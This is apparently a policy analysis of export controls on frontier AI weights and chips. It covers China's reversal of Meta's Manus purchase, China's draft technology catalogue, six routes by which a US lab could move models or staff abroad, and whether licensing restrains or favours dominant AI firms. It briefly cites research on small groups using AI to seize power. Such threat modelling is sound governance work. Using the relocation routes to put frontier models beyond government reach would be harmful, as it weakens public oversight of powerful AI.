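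Cloud companies are another source of evidence. A provider knows who pays for an account, how many chips the customer rents and how much data goes in and out. It may not know what the data is, particularly if the customer encrypts it. US investigators can compel an American provider to hand over records it controls, even if it stores them abroad. To get records from a Norwegian provider, they would normally have to ask Norway for help. In either case, they would need to know which account to ask about.

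Violations would be easier to detect if officials knew which models existed. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the framework for testing models before release is voluntary. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, comes closer to a reporting requirement. Large developers must publish information when they release a new frontier model, and send state emergency officials summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. But they must report stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury, and the law does not require them to report an authorized move abroad. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers, which could help the witnesses BIS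 would depend on.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic appears to be the only public export-control action over the weights of a frontier model. The 17 people the government counted in November all face charges over semiconductors. The lack of other cases over weights is weak evidence of whether anyone has moved them abroad, since a company could have sent a model to most countries without leaving a record that BIS would see.

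## China's attempts to keep AI companies and technology from leaving

China's government has tried to keep Chinese AI companies and technology from leaving. In 2026 it made Meta give up an AI start-up that had already moved from China to Singapore, and in October it proposed new limits on sending AI technology to any foreign country. There is no public case of the US government stopping an American AI company from moving abroad.

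### The Manus case

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that the agent came out in March 2025 and that the company became a Singapore business that summer, laying off staff in China in the process. The company moved its software, brand and some of its staff, but it had no frontier model to move because it had built the agent largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's.

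Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025. Siegler's *Manus* (2025) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Meta was paying more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation soon afterwards, although Meta maintained that the deal "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

In January China's commerce ministry announced that it would check the deal against the country's rules on export controls, technology exports and outbound investment. In March the Financial Times reported that officials had called two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country during the review. In late April the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks, part of China's economic planning agency, prohibited the purchase and told the parties to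 undo it.

The office did not explain how rules on foreign investment in China applied to an American company buying a Singaporean one. Presumably it reasoned that the technology and the original business were Chinese.

Officials had practical leverage, though their legal authority was less clear. Two of the founders were in China and could not leave. Meta also risked losing revenue from customers in China, which came to about $18 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising aimed at people abroad. It isn't clear which pressure mattered more. The travel ban worked only because the founders had gone to Beijing, and officials would have had much less hold over them in Singapore.

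Undoing the deal took months. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June Meta had separated the two companies' data and told its staff to stop using Manus, while Manus's founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back. On 11 August Manus announced it was becoming independent again. It also warned some users that it would delete data they had created since the purchase. The deletion date was 24 August, according to *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block* (Stanciuc, 2026).

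By early September, Manus's original founders were running the company again. Meta had owned Manus for months, so the Chinese government reversed a completed deal, although TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) calls the purchase "proposed". China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) reports that Manus's ownership is still unsettled and that the Chinese company Tencent might become the largest shareholder. If Tencent became the ultimate parent, Manus would need a US licence to buy advanced chips even in Singapore.

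China therefore stopped the sale, but Manus is still based in Singapore, and the order could not remove whatever Meta's engineers had learned from working with it. Other Chinese founders may decide to set up abroad before they have staff, software or a company in China for officials to claim, though one case is not enough to predict how many will.

### The technology catalogue and TikTok

China's main control on know-how is the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. China's Ministry of Commerce (2025) explains that nobody may export prohibited technologies, and that exporting restricted ones requires a licence. Companies can export other technologies freely but must register the contract. For restricted technologies, the exporter needs preliminary approval before beginning serious negotiations with a foreign buyer, so officials learn about a deal early.

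The catalogue dates from 2001. Its best-known use came in August 2020, when President Trump was trying to make the Chinese company ByteDance sell the US business of TikTok, its video app. On 28 August the Chinese government added technology for personalized recommendations based on data analysis to the restricted category. That description fits the algorithm that chooses videos for TikTok's users. ByteDance could still sell the US business, but it now needed the Chinese government's permission to include the algorithm.

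No sale took place that year, partly because of the catalogue and partly because of American court rulings and a change of president. The catalogue also affected the eventual settlement. In January 2026 a group of mostly non-Chinese investors took over the US business through a joint venture, in which ByteDance kept just under 20 percent. ByteDance kept ownership of the algorithm and licensed it to the venture. A Chinese official had described this kind of licence in September 2025, when the two governments announced the outline of a deal.

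The Chinese government had written a new entry during a negotiation, much as the US Commerce Department later wrote a new licence requirement for Anthropic overnight. Unlike that requirement, the Chinese entry was a public rule for every company with that technology.

### The draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The two ministries (2026) invited comments until 15 November.

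Under the draft, much depends on what a developer trained the model on and who will use it, whereas the United States set one threshold for all models, 10^26 training operations. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, gives the details in *What Is the “Chinese AI Ban” About?* (2026). Developers could not export a large model trained on "core data", Chinese law's category for the data most important to national security. A model of any size trained on "important data", the next category down, would need a licence. Agents above a certain level of performance would also need a licence, and the ministries would ban exports of agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

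Some entries in China's draft export controls depend on how capable the technology is. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) says the controls target the leading general-purpose models. Xie and Huang (2026), writing for the state news agency Xinhua, report a proposed ban on exporting technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and a licence requirement for technology that uses it to find software vulnerabilities. Officials told them that "non-state actors" might otherwise obtain the malicious-code technology. On the hardware side, Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists the design of certain stacked AI chips among the restricted technologies.

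Under the ministry's test, a developer is exporting if restricted technology moves out of China. The table shows how this test applies to a developer with a model in the restricted category, based on the ministry's answers to press questions, as transcribed by CCTV News (2026).

| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Answers foreign users through a website, app or programming interface | Outside the control |
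| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices abroad | Outside the control |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | An export, but it can get an automatic licence |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | An export that needs an ordinary licence |
| Publishes the technology as open source | An export, with an automatic licence |
| Continues to share technology that is already public | Outside the control |

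With an automatic licence, the developer files the details and can go ahead almost at once. A Chinese laboratory would therefore have to tell the government before publishing a restricted model, whereas an American laboratory can generally publish weights without telling BIS.

China's draft exempts online access, so Chinese companies can keep selling to foreigners from servers in China. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says that in July officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models. In June, by contrast, the US Commerce Department had treated foreign access itself as requiring a licence in Anthropic's case.

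Since 16 October, the ministries have required exporters to register before exporting any of the 40 technologies, including for transfers already under way. Exporters must identify themselves and the recipient, and state the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected price. This requirement lasts until the final version of the revised catalogue takes effect.

A company has to register in three situations: when it transfers ownership of the technology abroad, when it licenses the technology for use abroad, and when a foreign party becomes the owner or actual controller of technology in China. The ministry can add other situations by notice. The third situation looks like a response to deals such as Meta's. If a foreign company bought a Chinese laboratory, the laboratory would have to register even if no files left China.

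Registration does not seem to require approval. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) quotes a translation of Yuyuan Tantian's post in which the two developers "obtained" rights to release and license their models abroad. In the original Chinese, Yuyuan Tantian writes that they registered and then completed the releases and licensing. The Chinese wording fits the announcement better, since companies are asked to register, with no mention of waiting for an answer. Even so, a company that has just told the ministry about a sensitive sale would be taking a risk if it ignored a phone call asking it to stop.

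The draft is weakest at the point where a private company would probably start moving its technology abroad. A laboratory could get an automatic licence to run its model on its own servers in Singapore and later sell the Singaporean business. The duty to register a change of control covers technology "inside China", and the laboratory could argue that this copy had already left. Officials might well reject that argument, but the abandoned US rule had a similar gap because it set no condition on later changes of ownership.

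### What the United States could do in a similar case

If a Swiss company wanted to buy an American AI laboratory and move it to Zurich, the US government would have some of the powers that China used against Manus, but most of them are outside export law.

| Power | China | US export law | Other US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep founders and staff in the country | Travel bans during a review | None | Narrow passport powers; court orders in criminal cases |
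| Block or undo a foreign purchase | Security review of foreign investment | None | Review by a committee of government departments |
| Control the technology itself | Catalogue, covering every destination | The EAR, with no current entry for ordinary closed weights | Trade-secret law, if the owner objects |
| Learn of a transfer in advance | Registration of listed technologies | No general duty for ordinary closed weights | Advance notice of some foreign purchases |

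Chinese and US controls differ most in their power over company founders and staff. China's exit law lets officials stop citizens who might endanger national security or interests from leaving the country, without first charging them with a crime. US export law can limit what engineers disclose and, for some military work, whom they help, but it cannot stop them from leaving the country.

The US State Department can revoke a passport on national security grounds. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld its decision to revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing American agents abroad. Officials would find it hard to apply that precedent to an engineer with a job offer from a Zurich software company. They could more easily keep someone in the country after charging them with theft or an export offence, because a judge can take away a defendant's passport, but they would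 have no grounds for a charge if the move was lawful.

The United States is much closer to China in how it controls foreign purchases of companies. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), chaired by the Treasury Secretary, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, and the president can block a deal or order the buyer to undo it. In August 2020, President Trump ordered ByteDance to undo its purchase of Musical.ly, a Shanghai-based app company it had bought almost three years earlier and merged into TikTok. Both companies were Chinese, but the US government claimed authority over the deal because Musical.ly had an American business. That claim was at least as far-reaching as China's over Manus.

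CFIUS could therefore stop the Swiss purchase if it found a security risk that conditions could not reduce. But it could more easily miss such a deal since the repeal of the control on weights. Some buyers must notify CFIUS in advance if the target makes technology that would need a licence to export to them. Ordinary closed weights no longer need a licence for Switzerland, so the weights alone would not usually trigger that duty. CFIUS can still open a review itself if it learns of the deal.

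CFIUS review also requires a foreign buyer. If the laboratory's American owners set up a Swiss parent company and kept most of the shares, CFIUS would probably have no foreign purchase to review. The same would probably be true if they started a second company in Zurich and sent it a copy of the weights. Manus's move to Singapore was closer to these arrangements than to a sale, and China did not stop it either.

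The catalogue's restrictions on technology exports apply to every country, so a Chinese company gains little by choosing a friendly destination. The ministry does promise easier treatment, though, for some exchanges among members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a body that China supports. Yuyuan Tantian contrasts China's approach with American rules that sort countries by how far Washington trusts them. The contrast is fair for chips but less so for model weights, because the default licence requirement in the January 2025 US rule covered every country.

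A group would currently find it easier to leave the United States than China, because BIS would have to send an is-informed letter to stop it taking ordinary closed weights to Switzerland. BIS would first have to learn of the move in time, a problem that China's registration duty addresses. BIS already collects monthly reports on some chip exports. If it also required laboratories to report before they sent closed weights abroad or came under foreign control, it would have a chance to send the letter while the model was still in the United States.

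## Six relocation cases tested against the rules

Whether a move abroad needs a US licence depends on what moves, where it goes and who receives it, so a laboratory may need a licence for one plan but not for a very similar one. The six plans below involve an American AI laboratory or people who work there. In all six, any model involved is a general-purpose closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. There are no Chinese owners or customers, no blacklisted parties and no military use, and BIS has not sent the laboratory an is-informed letter.

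| Plan | What moves | January 2025 rule, as written | May 2025 to November 2026, as enforced | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy the weights to the laboratory's own data centre in London | Weights | Licence exception (AIA), with security conditions | No licence | No licence |
| 2. Copy them to its own data centre in the UAE | Weights, and chips for the site | Weights: AIA, with security conditions. Chips: universal approval or a licence | Weights: no licence. Chips: licence, except for approved companies from July 2026 | Weights: no licence. Chips: licence, except for approved companies |
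| 3. Build a data centre in Malaysia | Chips, then weights | Chips: universal approval or a licence. Weights: AIA, with security conditions | No licence | No licence, with monthly reports on the chips |
| 4. Staff leave, found a Swiss company, buy chips and train a new model | People, and chips from a supplier | Chips: licence within the Swiss quota, or national approval | No licence | No licence |
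| 5. Keep the model in the United States and use it through foreign affiliates | Access | No licence | No licence, except for two Anthropic models in June 2026 | No licence |
| 6. Move the laboratory's headquarters abroad | Possibly nothing but people | No licence for the move, but AIA may no longer apply | No licence | No licence for the move, but chips for some countries may then need one |

For weights, "no licence" in the fourth column means that BIS had promised not to enforce a requirement that was still in the regulations.

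### A copy in London

If the laboratory already has servers in London, only the weights have to move. Under the January 2025 rule, the laboratory could have used AIA for both the weights and any new chips. If the site was to receive chips with a combined TPP of 253 million, equal to about 16,000 H100s, the supplier would have had to send BIS a certificate before the first shipment. BIS would therefore have heard about a large new cluster in London, but not necessarily about the model the laboratory copied onto it.

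Today the laboratory's managers can make the decision themselves. BIS could send an is-informed letter before the transfer, which would stop a law-abiding company from making the copy. A later letter would not require the company to bring the copy back, because keeping a file in London is not a new export.

A late letter could still make the copy much less useful. If the letter had the same terms as the June 2026 order, the laboratory would need a licence to release the model to any foreign person, including its own British engineers. American engineers in London could arguably keep running the model, but the laboratory could not give it to a British company without a licence. The laboratory would probably obey while most of its staff, servers and customers were in the United States.

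Officials would also need a reason to object. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the United States as committed to spreading American technology abroad for legitimate commercial purposes. A copy in London that serves British customers fits that policy well. From the outside, it would look the same as a copy that the company's leaders planned to use later to leave the United States.

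### A copy in the United Arab Emirates

The law on weights is almost the same for Abu Dhabi as for London, because AIA also covered an American company's secure sites outside the favoured countries. The chip rules make moving to the UAE harder than moving to the UK. OpenAI and xAI are on BIS's approved list, but Anthropic would need a licence or the Commerce Secretary's agreement to add it to the list.

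In May 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, and expected the first 200 megawatts to start operating in 2026. The Abu Dhabi company G42 was to build the site, and OpenAI and Oracle were to operate it.

The January 2025 rule would have made that arrangement difficult. The Bureau of Industry and Security required both the owner and the operator of the chips to have approval. If G42 had owned the chips, it could have obtained only national approval, which had a 2027 limit equivalent to about 140,000 Nvidia B200 chips. A one-gigawatt site could run roughly 430,000 B200s, assuming each needs 2.3 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment.

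Under the 7 percent limit, an American owner with universal approval would have needed more than six million chips in total to install 430,000 in the UAE.

BIS could still interfere with such a site now by taking the laboratory off the approved list, which would affect the next delivery but not the chips already running, or by sending a letter about the weights. The host also has influence over the site. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser. A group that wanted to be free of government control would gain little by putting its only copy of a model in a building his company owned.

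### A data centre in Malaysia

In this case, the laboratory moves chips first and weights later. Building in Malaysia is normal for large American technology companies. Google, for example, announced in May 2024 that it would spend $2 billion there, partly on its first data centre in the country.

Under the January 2025 rule, a laboratory with universal approval had to tell BIS about a new site 180 days before any chips went there. It could instead have applied for a licence, and Perkins Coie reads the rule as giving companies with American headquarters a presumption of approval. But the rule applied the national quota to chips going "to or within" countries like Malaysia, so BIS could have argued that the laboratory's order counted towards Malaysia's quota.

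From May 2025 to November 2026, the laboratory could have built the site without a licence or advance notice. Now it can have chips delivered without a licence as long as the exporter files monthly reports. Under the old rule, BIS officials would have had six months to object before the first server arrived, but now they may not learn of a delivery until they read the report.

Because this exclusion is in an interim rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could still narrow it. BIS could also send a letter requiring a licence for the next shipment. Malaysia's own permit rules would matter if the laboratory later wanted to move the chips elsewhere.

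### A new company in Switzerland

In this case, the people move without the old model and found a company that buys its chips from a supplier. Mistral began in a similar way in 2023, when researchers left Google DeepMind and Meta to start it in Paris.

The January 2025 rule would have restricted the new company mainly by limiting its access to chips. The Swiss quota, shared by all buyers, was equivalent to about 22,000 B200s. The company would have needed a firm purchase order before its supplier could apply for a licence, and the licence would normally have lasted only a year. This would be difficult for a start-up, because investors might want to see the licence before paying for the chips.

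National approval would have allowed more, but BIS designed the limits to keep approved companies behind the frontier. It set them at about the size of cluster that leading developers would have needed 12 months, or one generation, earlier. The limit rose each quarter:

- 633 million TPP in early 2025, or about 17,600 B200s
- 3.48 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about 96,700
- 4.27 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026, or about 118,700

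A Swiss company that wanted 100,000 B200s would therefore have had to wait until October 2026. Several US departments would have reviewed its application, and the US government could have asked the Swiss government for assurances first. Even a country that welcomed the company would have had to take part in the American control system.

Now the company can order 100,000 B200s, or a million, without asking BIS. The main decisions are up to investors, Nvidia and the electricity supplier. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNBC in March 2024 that a chip of this generation would cost $30,000 to $40,000. At that price, 100,000 would cost $3 billion to $4 billion, excluding buildings, networking and power.

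If the company had a Chinese ultimate parent, it would need a licence under all three versions of the law. If it didn't, BIS would have to single out the company or the country. BIS could tell suppliers by letter that they needed a licence to supply the company, or put the company on the Entity List if it found grounds. The Commerce Secretary could also extend to Switzerland the licence requirement that covers five countries, but that would affect every Swiss bank and university that wanted advanced chips. Any of these measures would work best before the company had its first large cluster.

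The founders' former employer might act sooner than BIS. It could sue them for stealing trade secrets if they took unpublished code or training methods, even if they needed no export licence. Its case would be much weaker if they took only their experience.

### A model that stays in the United States

A group might keep its model on American servers and let affiliates in Zurich or Singapore use it over the internet, so that only access crosses the border. The affiliates can sell services and hire local staff without a new data centre.

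The affiliates' staff can have ordinary accounts without much legal difficulty. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS has not usually treated such use as an export, as long as the users receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. But an engineer in Zurich who maintains the system may need to see source code or copy the weights to repair it, and that could be an export even though the servers never leave Oregon. An export of this kind to Switzerland would usually need no licence at present, but it would if BIS had sent a letter covering the model.

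The laboratory decides who gets access unless the government intervenes, as the Commerce Department did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. A court might eventually have found that remote use was not an export, but the affiliates would have had no service while they waited for a ruling. The House version of the Remote Access Security Act would remove much of that doubt.

This plan is the easiest of the six to carry out and to undo. It gives a group foreign customers and staff, but the government can still reach the servers, the weights and the people in charge of both.

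### A headquarters abroad

Moving the headquarters can mean moving executives to another country, putting a foreign parent company above the American one, or both. Neither is an export in itself. The weights and chips can stay where they are, although the rules for later exports may change.

Under the January 2025 rule, a laboratory that moved to Dublin could have kept using AIA, because Ireland was a favoured country. One that moved its headquarters and ultimate parent to Zurich could no longer have used AIA to send chips or new weights to its own London data centre.

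The laboratory might have had trouble in San Francisco too, because the exemption for foreign employees also depended on where their company was based. The laboratory could have argued that its American subsidiary had its own headquarters in San Francisco. If BIS had rejected that argument, an Indian researcher who had worked with the model for years might have needed a licence.

The same move would have much milder consequences today. The laboratory would lose the exclusion for Malaysia and the four other countries, so it would need licences for later chip deliveries there. If it had a data centre in the UAE, it might also worry about its place on the approved list.

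The board and shareholders would normally decide on the move, but some laboratories have made promises that limit their choice. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said OpenAI had committed to stay in the state when he agreed not to oppose its restructuring in October 2025. US tax law generally treats a new foreign parent as an American company if the US company's former shareholders own at least 80 percent of it, unless the group has substantial business in the new country. Foreign ownership would also complicate any classified work for the US government.

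BIS has no obvious power to stop a company from moving its headquarters, but it could send the company a letter restricting the export of its model weights. If the executives then moved to Zurich, they might not be able to lawfully take the model with them.

### Time, power and suppliers

A group can run an existing model on a modest number of rented chips. It needs far more chips to train a competitive successor, and most of the delay in doing so comes from construction.

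The International Energy Agency estimates in *Energy and AI* (2025) that a data centre can be ready in two to three years, but that new transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies. Companies can sometimes build much faster. Elon Musk's xAI says it built its first cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis in 122 days in 2024. It used an empty factory and brought in gas turbines because the local grid could not supply enough power at first. A group could look for a similar building abroad but would also need a government willing to approve the turbines.

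In July 2025 OpenAI announced a site near Narvik, Norway, with Nscale and Aker, that was to have 100,000 Nvidia processors and 230 megawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, or 2.3 kilowatts per processor. A site of that size running at full power in Switzerland would add about 3.5 percent to the country's electricity demand, which is about 57 terawatt-hours a year, or 6.5 gigawatts on average. A Swiss start-up would find that much power hard to arrange without the support of the government and a large utility.

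Once the site was running, training would be comparatively quick. At 40 percent of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, 100,000 B200s perform about 9 × 10^19 operations a second:

100,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 9 × 10^19

They would reach 10^26 operations in about 13 days and 10^27 in about 129 days, which is less time than most companies need to get a building connected to the grid.

The long construction time helps the US government. BIS may have only minutes to stop a transfer of weights, but it could have months or years to notice a new data centre, ask who will use it and restrict later shipments of chips. In November 2025, xAI and the Saudi company Humain announced plans for a data centre of about 500 megawatts in Saudi Arabia. Like the projects in Norway and Abu Dhabi, it was a commercial project of a laboratory that kept its headquarters in the United States. A company preparing to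 leave could announce the same kind of project for the same commercial reasons, so BIS would still have to decide that something was wrong. These figures are also targets, and companies often delay, shrink or drop such plans.

In all three projects, the American laboratory relied on a partner to build or own at least part of the site. This saves money and time, but a partner can sell the building, run short of funds or refuse to renew a contract. A group that moved to get more control over its model would have to weigh that risk against the cost of building its own site.

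Renting from a cloud company would avoid most of the construction. But the group would probably still depend on an American supplier, since Synergy Research Group, a market research company, estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70 percent of the European cloud market. Using a European provider would leave the group somewhat less exposed to US government control, though the provider's most powerful chips would usually come from Nvidia too.

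The main alternatives to Nvidia's chips are also American, including AMD's processors and the ones Google designs for its own data centres. Factories in Taiwan make many of these chips, but the foreign direct product rule brings the chips under US jurisdiction. A group with 100,000 chips installed could keep using them after BIS cut off its supply, but within a few years its rivals would have faster ones, and it would struggle to replace those that failed. Export controls could therefore do more to stop a relocated group from keeping up with rivals than to stop it from using the model it brought.

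### Publishing the weights

A laboratory could also remove its model from export control by publishing the weights without restriction. Giving the file to a few chosen partners would not count as publishing.

Publishing the weights would achieve little for most of the plans above, since the laboratory can already send ordinary closed weights to London, Abu Dhabi, Malaysia or Zurich without a licence. It would matter more if BIS restored a general control or was about to restrict that particular model. If the laboratory published after receiving an is-informed letter, its legal position would be uncertain. It could argue that the model was now public and outside the EAR, but BIS could reply that the weights were still controlled when the laboratory uploaded them, so the upload itself broke the rule.

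A group that wants an exclusive advantage would lose it by publishing the model's weights. Competitors could run the model without spending months and billions of dollars training their own, and they could build on it in secret. The group could not withdraw the weights if it later changed its mind. It might also end up worse off than its rivals, because once everyone has the same weights, the company with the most chips can run the most copies and improve them fastest. A laboratory that had just moved abroad, with a half-built data centre and an uncertain supply of new chips, is unlikely to be that company.

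The group could publish an older model and keep its newest one closed. That might win it customers and goodwill in its new country, but the newest model would still be subject to the EAR. Publication makes much more sense for a laboratory that wants as many people as possible to use its work.

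## Whether export licensing restrains powerful AI companies or favours them

A company whose AI is far stronger than anyone else's might become too powerful for a government to control. Export licensing could restrain such a company by giving officials a say in where it puts its models and chips. It could also make the company more powerful if officials exempt it and hold back its rivals. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) designed its rules to limit China's access to AI, so any effect on the balance of power inside the United States is a by-product.

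### Licensing as a check on a private group

People who see licensing as a check can argue that it makes a company depend on government permission, keeps large computing clusters within reach of US law, and gives officials a power they can use quickly.

American laboratories currently need little permission from BIS. They can send ordinary closed weights to Zurich and fill a data centre in Norway with chips without applying for a licence. Fear of what BIS might do next probably restrains them more than the current rules do. After the June 2026 order against Anthropic, for example, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 even though it had not received a letter itself.

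Licensing also does little to limit what a company does at home. It covers items that leave the country or reach a foreign person, but a group that wanted to seize power in the United States would probably keep its model there. An American executive with dangerous plans could have used either of Anthropic's restricted models in San Francisco without breaching the June order.

The claim about computing clusters is stronger for future chips than for existing ones. According to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, the United States, Europe and Japan account for 89 percent of the value added in chipmaking equipment, and they and a few other allies hold much of the world's computing capacity. Their governments can therefore influence who gets the resources needed to build advanced AI. The US share of that value added is only 41 percent, so the US government might need its allies' help to cut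 a company off completely. No current rule makes an American company keep its chips in the United States, and US law can reach a cluster in Oregon only if officials are willing to act against its owner.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as chips with serial numbers that inspectors can count. The June order is a partial counterexample, since Anthropic disabled two cloud models within hours. But the order worked only because Anthropic obeyed it, and insiders abroad might not. Officials can act fast, but they also have to be willing to. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models about a day after the first warning, but took 17 months after inspecting the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed to blacklist it.

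### Who gains from the exclusions

Since November 2026, companies with a US headquarters or parent have been able to receive advanced chips without a licence in five countries where most other companies need one. This helps the companies that already lead. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on how a small group could use AI to seize power, notes that as of April 2025 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. All three qualify, including London-based DeepMind, whose parent is American.

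But the exclusion covers a new company in Texas as well as OpenAI, so it mainly favours American companies over foreign ones. The approved list for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) helps incumbents more, because it names eight large American companies and leaves out the rest.

How much do limits on everyone else's chips concentrate capability? Forethought cites estimates that the cost of developing a frontier model rises 2.5-fold each year, while the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of three. Suppose a foreign developer can get only a ninth of the computing power that the leader used for its newest model. After two years of such progress, a ninth is enough to match that model:

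1/9 × 3 × 3 = 1

By then the leader has moved on. At these rates, limits on chips keep followers behind but do not shut them out.

A delay matters much more if AI begins to do AI research by itself. Forethought cites Davidson's estimate of a 40 percent chance that, within four months of that research being fully automated, better software alone would bring three years of progress at recent rates. A follower four months behind could then face a gap as large as the one between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

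Controls also burden the leading AI companies. An article in Lawfare points out that they can lock laboratories' own engineers out of their flagship models, and argues that barring noncitizens from this work does not entrench an American advantage that immigrants helped to build. A large company can afford lawyers to deal with such rules, but a start-up with ten engineers could suddenly lose the four who are on temporary visas.

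### Disputes over favouritism

When officials decide export licences case by case, a company's standing with the administration may affect the result. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) describes a style of government in which officials control access to something everyone needs and use that control to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules. The essay is mainly about President Trump's June 2026 executive order on voluntary review of new models, but it treats chip export controls as an earlier example of this. Under the order, the government and developers choose "trusted partners", a term the order does not define, who get new models early. One law firm soon advised companies to approach the agencies and position themselves for selection.

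Anthropic is the clearest example of a company out of favour with the Trump administration. According to the R Street Institute, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in February 2026, after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Four months later the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models but not OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although Anthropic said GPT-5.5 could find the same software flaws. R Street calls this selective use of export controls against a disfavoured firm.

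David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave a different explanation. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". The administration lifted the restrictions after 18 days, once Anthropic had a new safeguard. That fits a security motive better than a plan to ruin the company, but it would also fit an attempt to make the company more cooperative, which public evidence does not rule out.

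*What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* quotes Sacks's claim that Anthropic is running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it wants rules its competitors will struggle to meet. The essay adds that the June order may have helped Anthropic by setting a precedent for government licensing of models. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that the government should be able to block dangerous models. But Rozenshtein notes that Amodei also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

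Nvidia has faced the opposite complaint, that it was too close to the administration. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, personally lobbied Trump in 2025 to drop a ban on selling the H20 chip to China, according to Phenomenal World (2025). He argued that the United States is better off if China depends on American-designed chips than if it has none. In December 2025 Trump also agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200.

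Two senior Democrats, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, are investigating that decision. In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), they write that Huang and Nvidia directed at least $26 million towards Trump's priorities, such as the White House ballroom, before Trump approved the sales. They also allege that the Commerce Department licensed sales to Chinese companies with no physical presence at their listed addresses. They ask the department to preserve its records. The letter opens the investigation and contains no findings. The payments and the approval may be connected, but Huang's policy argument could also have persuaded a president who wanted more exports.

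The arrangement creates a conflict of interest, even if nobody did anything improper, because the government is supposed to judge whether each sale is safe but collects money only if it approves the sale. It charges a 25 percent tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. On $1 billion worth of chips, it would receive $250 million if it allowed the sale and nothing if it refused. Wyden and Neal call this an unconstitutional tax on exports.

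The most serious dispute concerns the Megaspeed investigation. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarizes a New York Times report, based on unnamed officials, that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and told them that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given permission. The case later moved to the Justice Department. When asked about Huang, Trump said, "I haven't heard he's done anything wrong" (Stanciuc, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, 2026).

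The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book". *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the department paused its inquiry because the Justice Department asked it to. That is plausible, since prosecutors often want other agencies to stand back from a criminal case. But it doesn't explain why Megaspeed stayed off the Entity List until late November 2026, even though other departments had wanted it there for months. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that only Commerce had the power to act, according to Rogelberg's *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (2026).

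BIS's regulations should have made such a delay less likely, because a committee of several departments decides by majority vote whether to add a company to the list. But Commerce chairs the committee and BIS publishes the listings, so a majority may achieve little if Commerce is reluctant.

In December, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported that Commerce investigators had turned to the FBI because, as one source put it, cases "died inside Commerce". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to testify about Nvidia on 17 December. The accusations come largely from unnamed insiders and political opponents, and prosecutors have announced no charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed. Even so, the dispute shows how much enforcement depends on the Commerce Department when a company has a powerful supplier or ally.

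### When the company and the president are allies

The argument for licensing as a check assumes that officials want to restrain the company. If the president and the company are allies, officials can use the same powers to protect it and weaken its competitors.

| Power | Company out of favour | Company in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | BIS can restrict its models overnight | BIS can leave its models alone |
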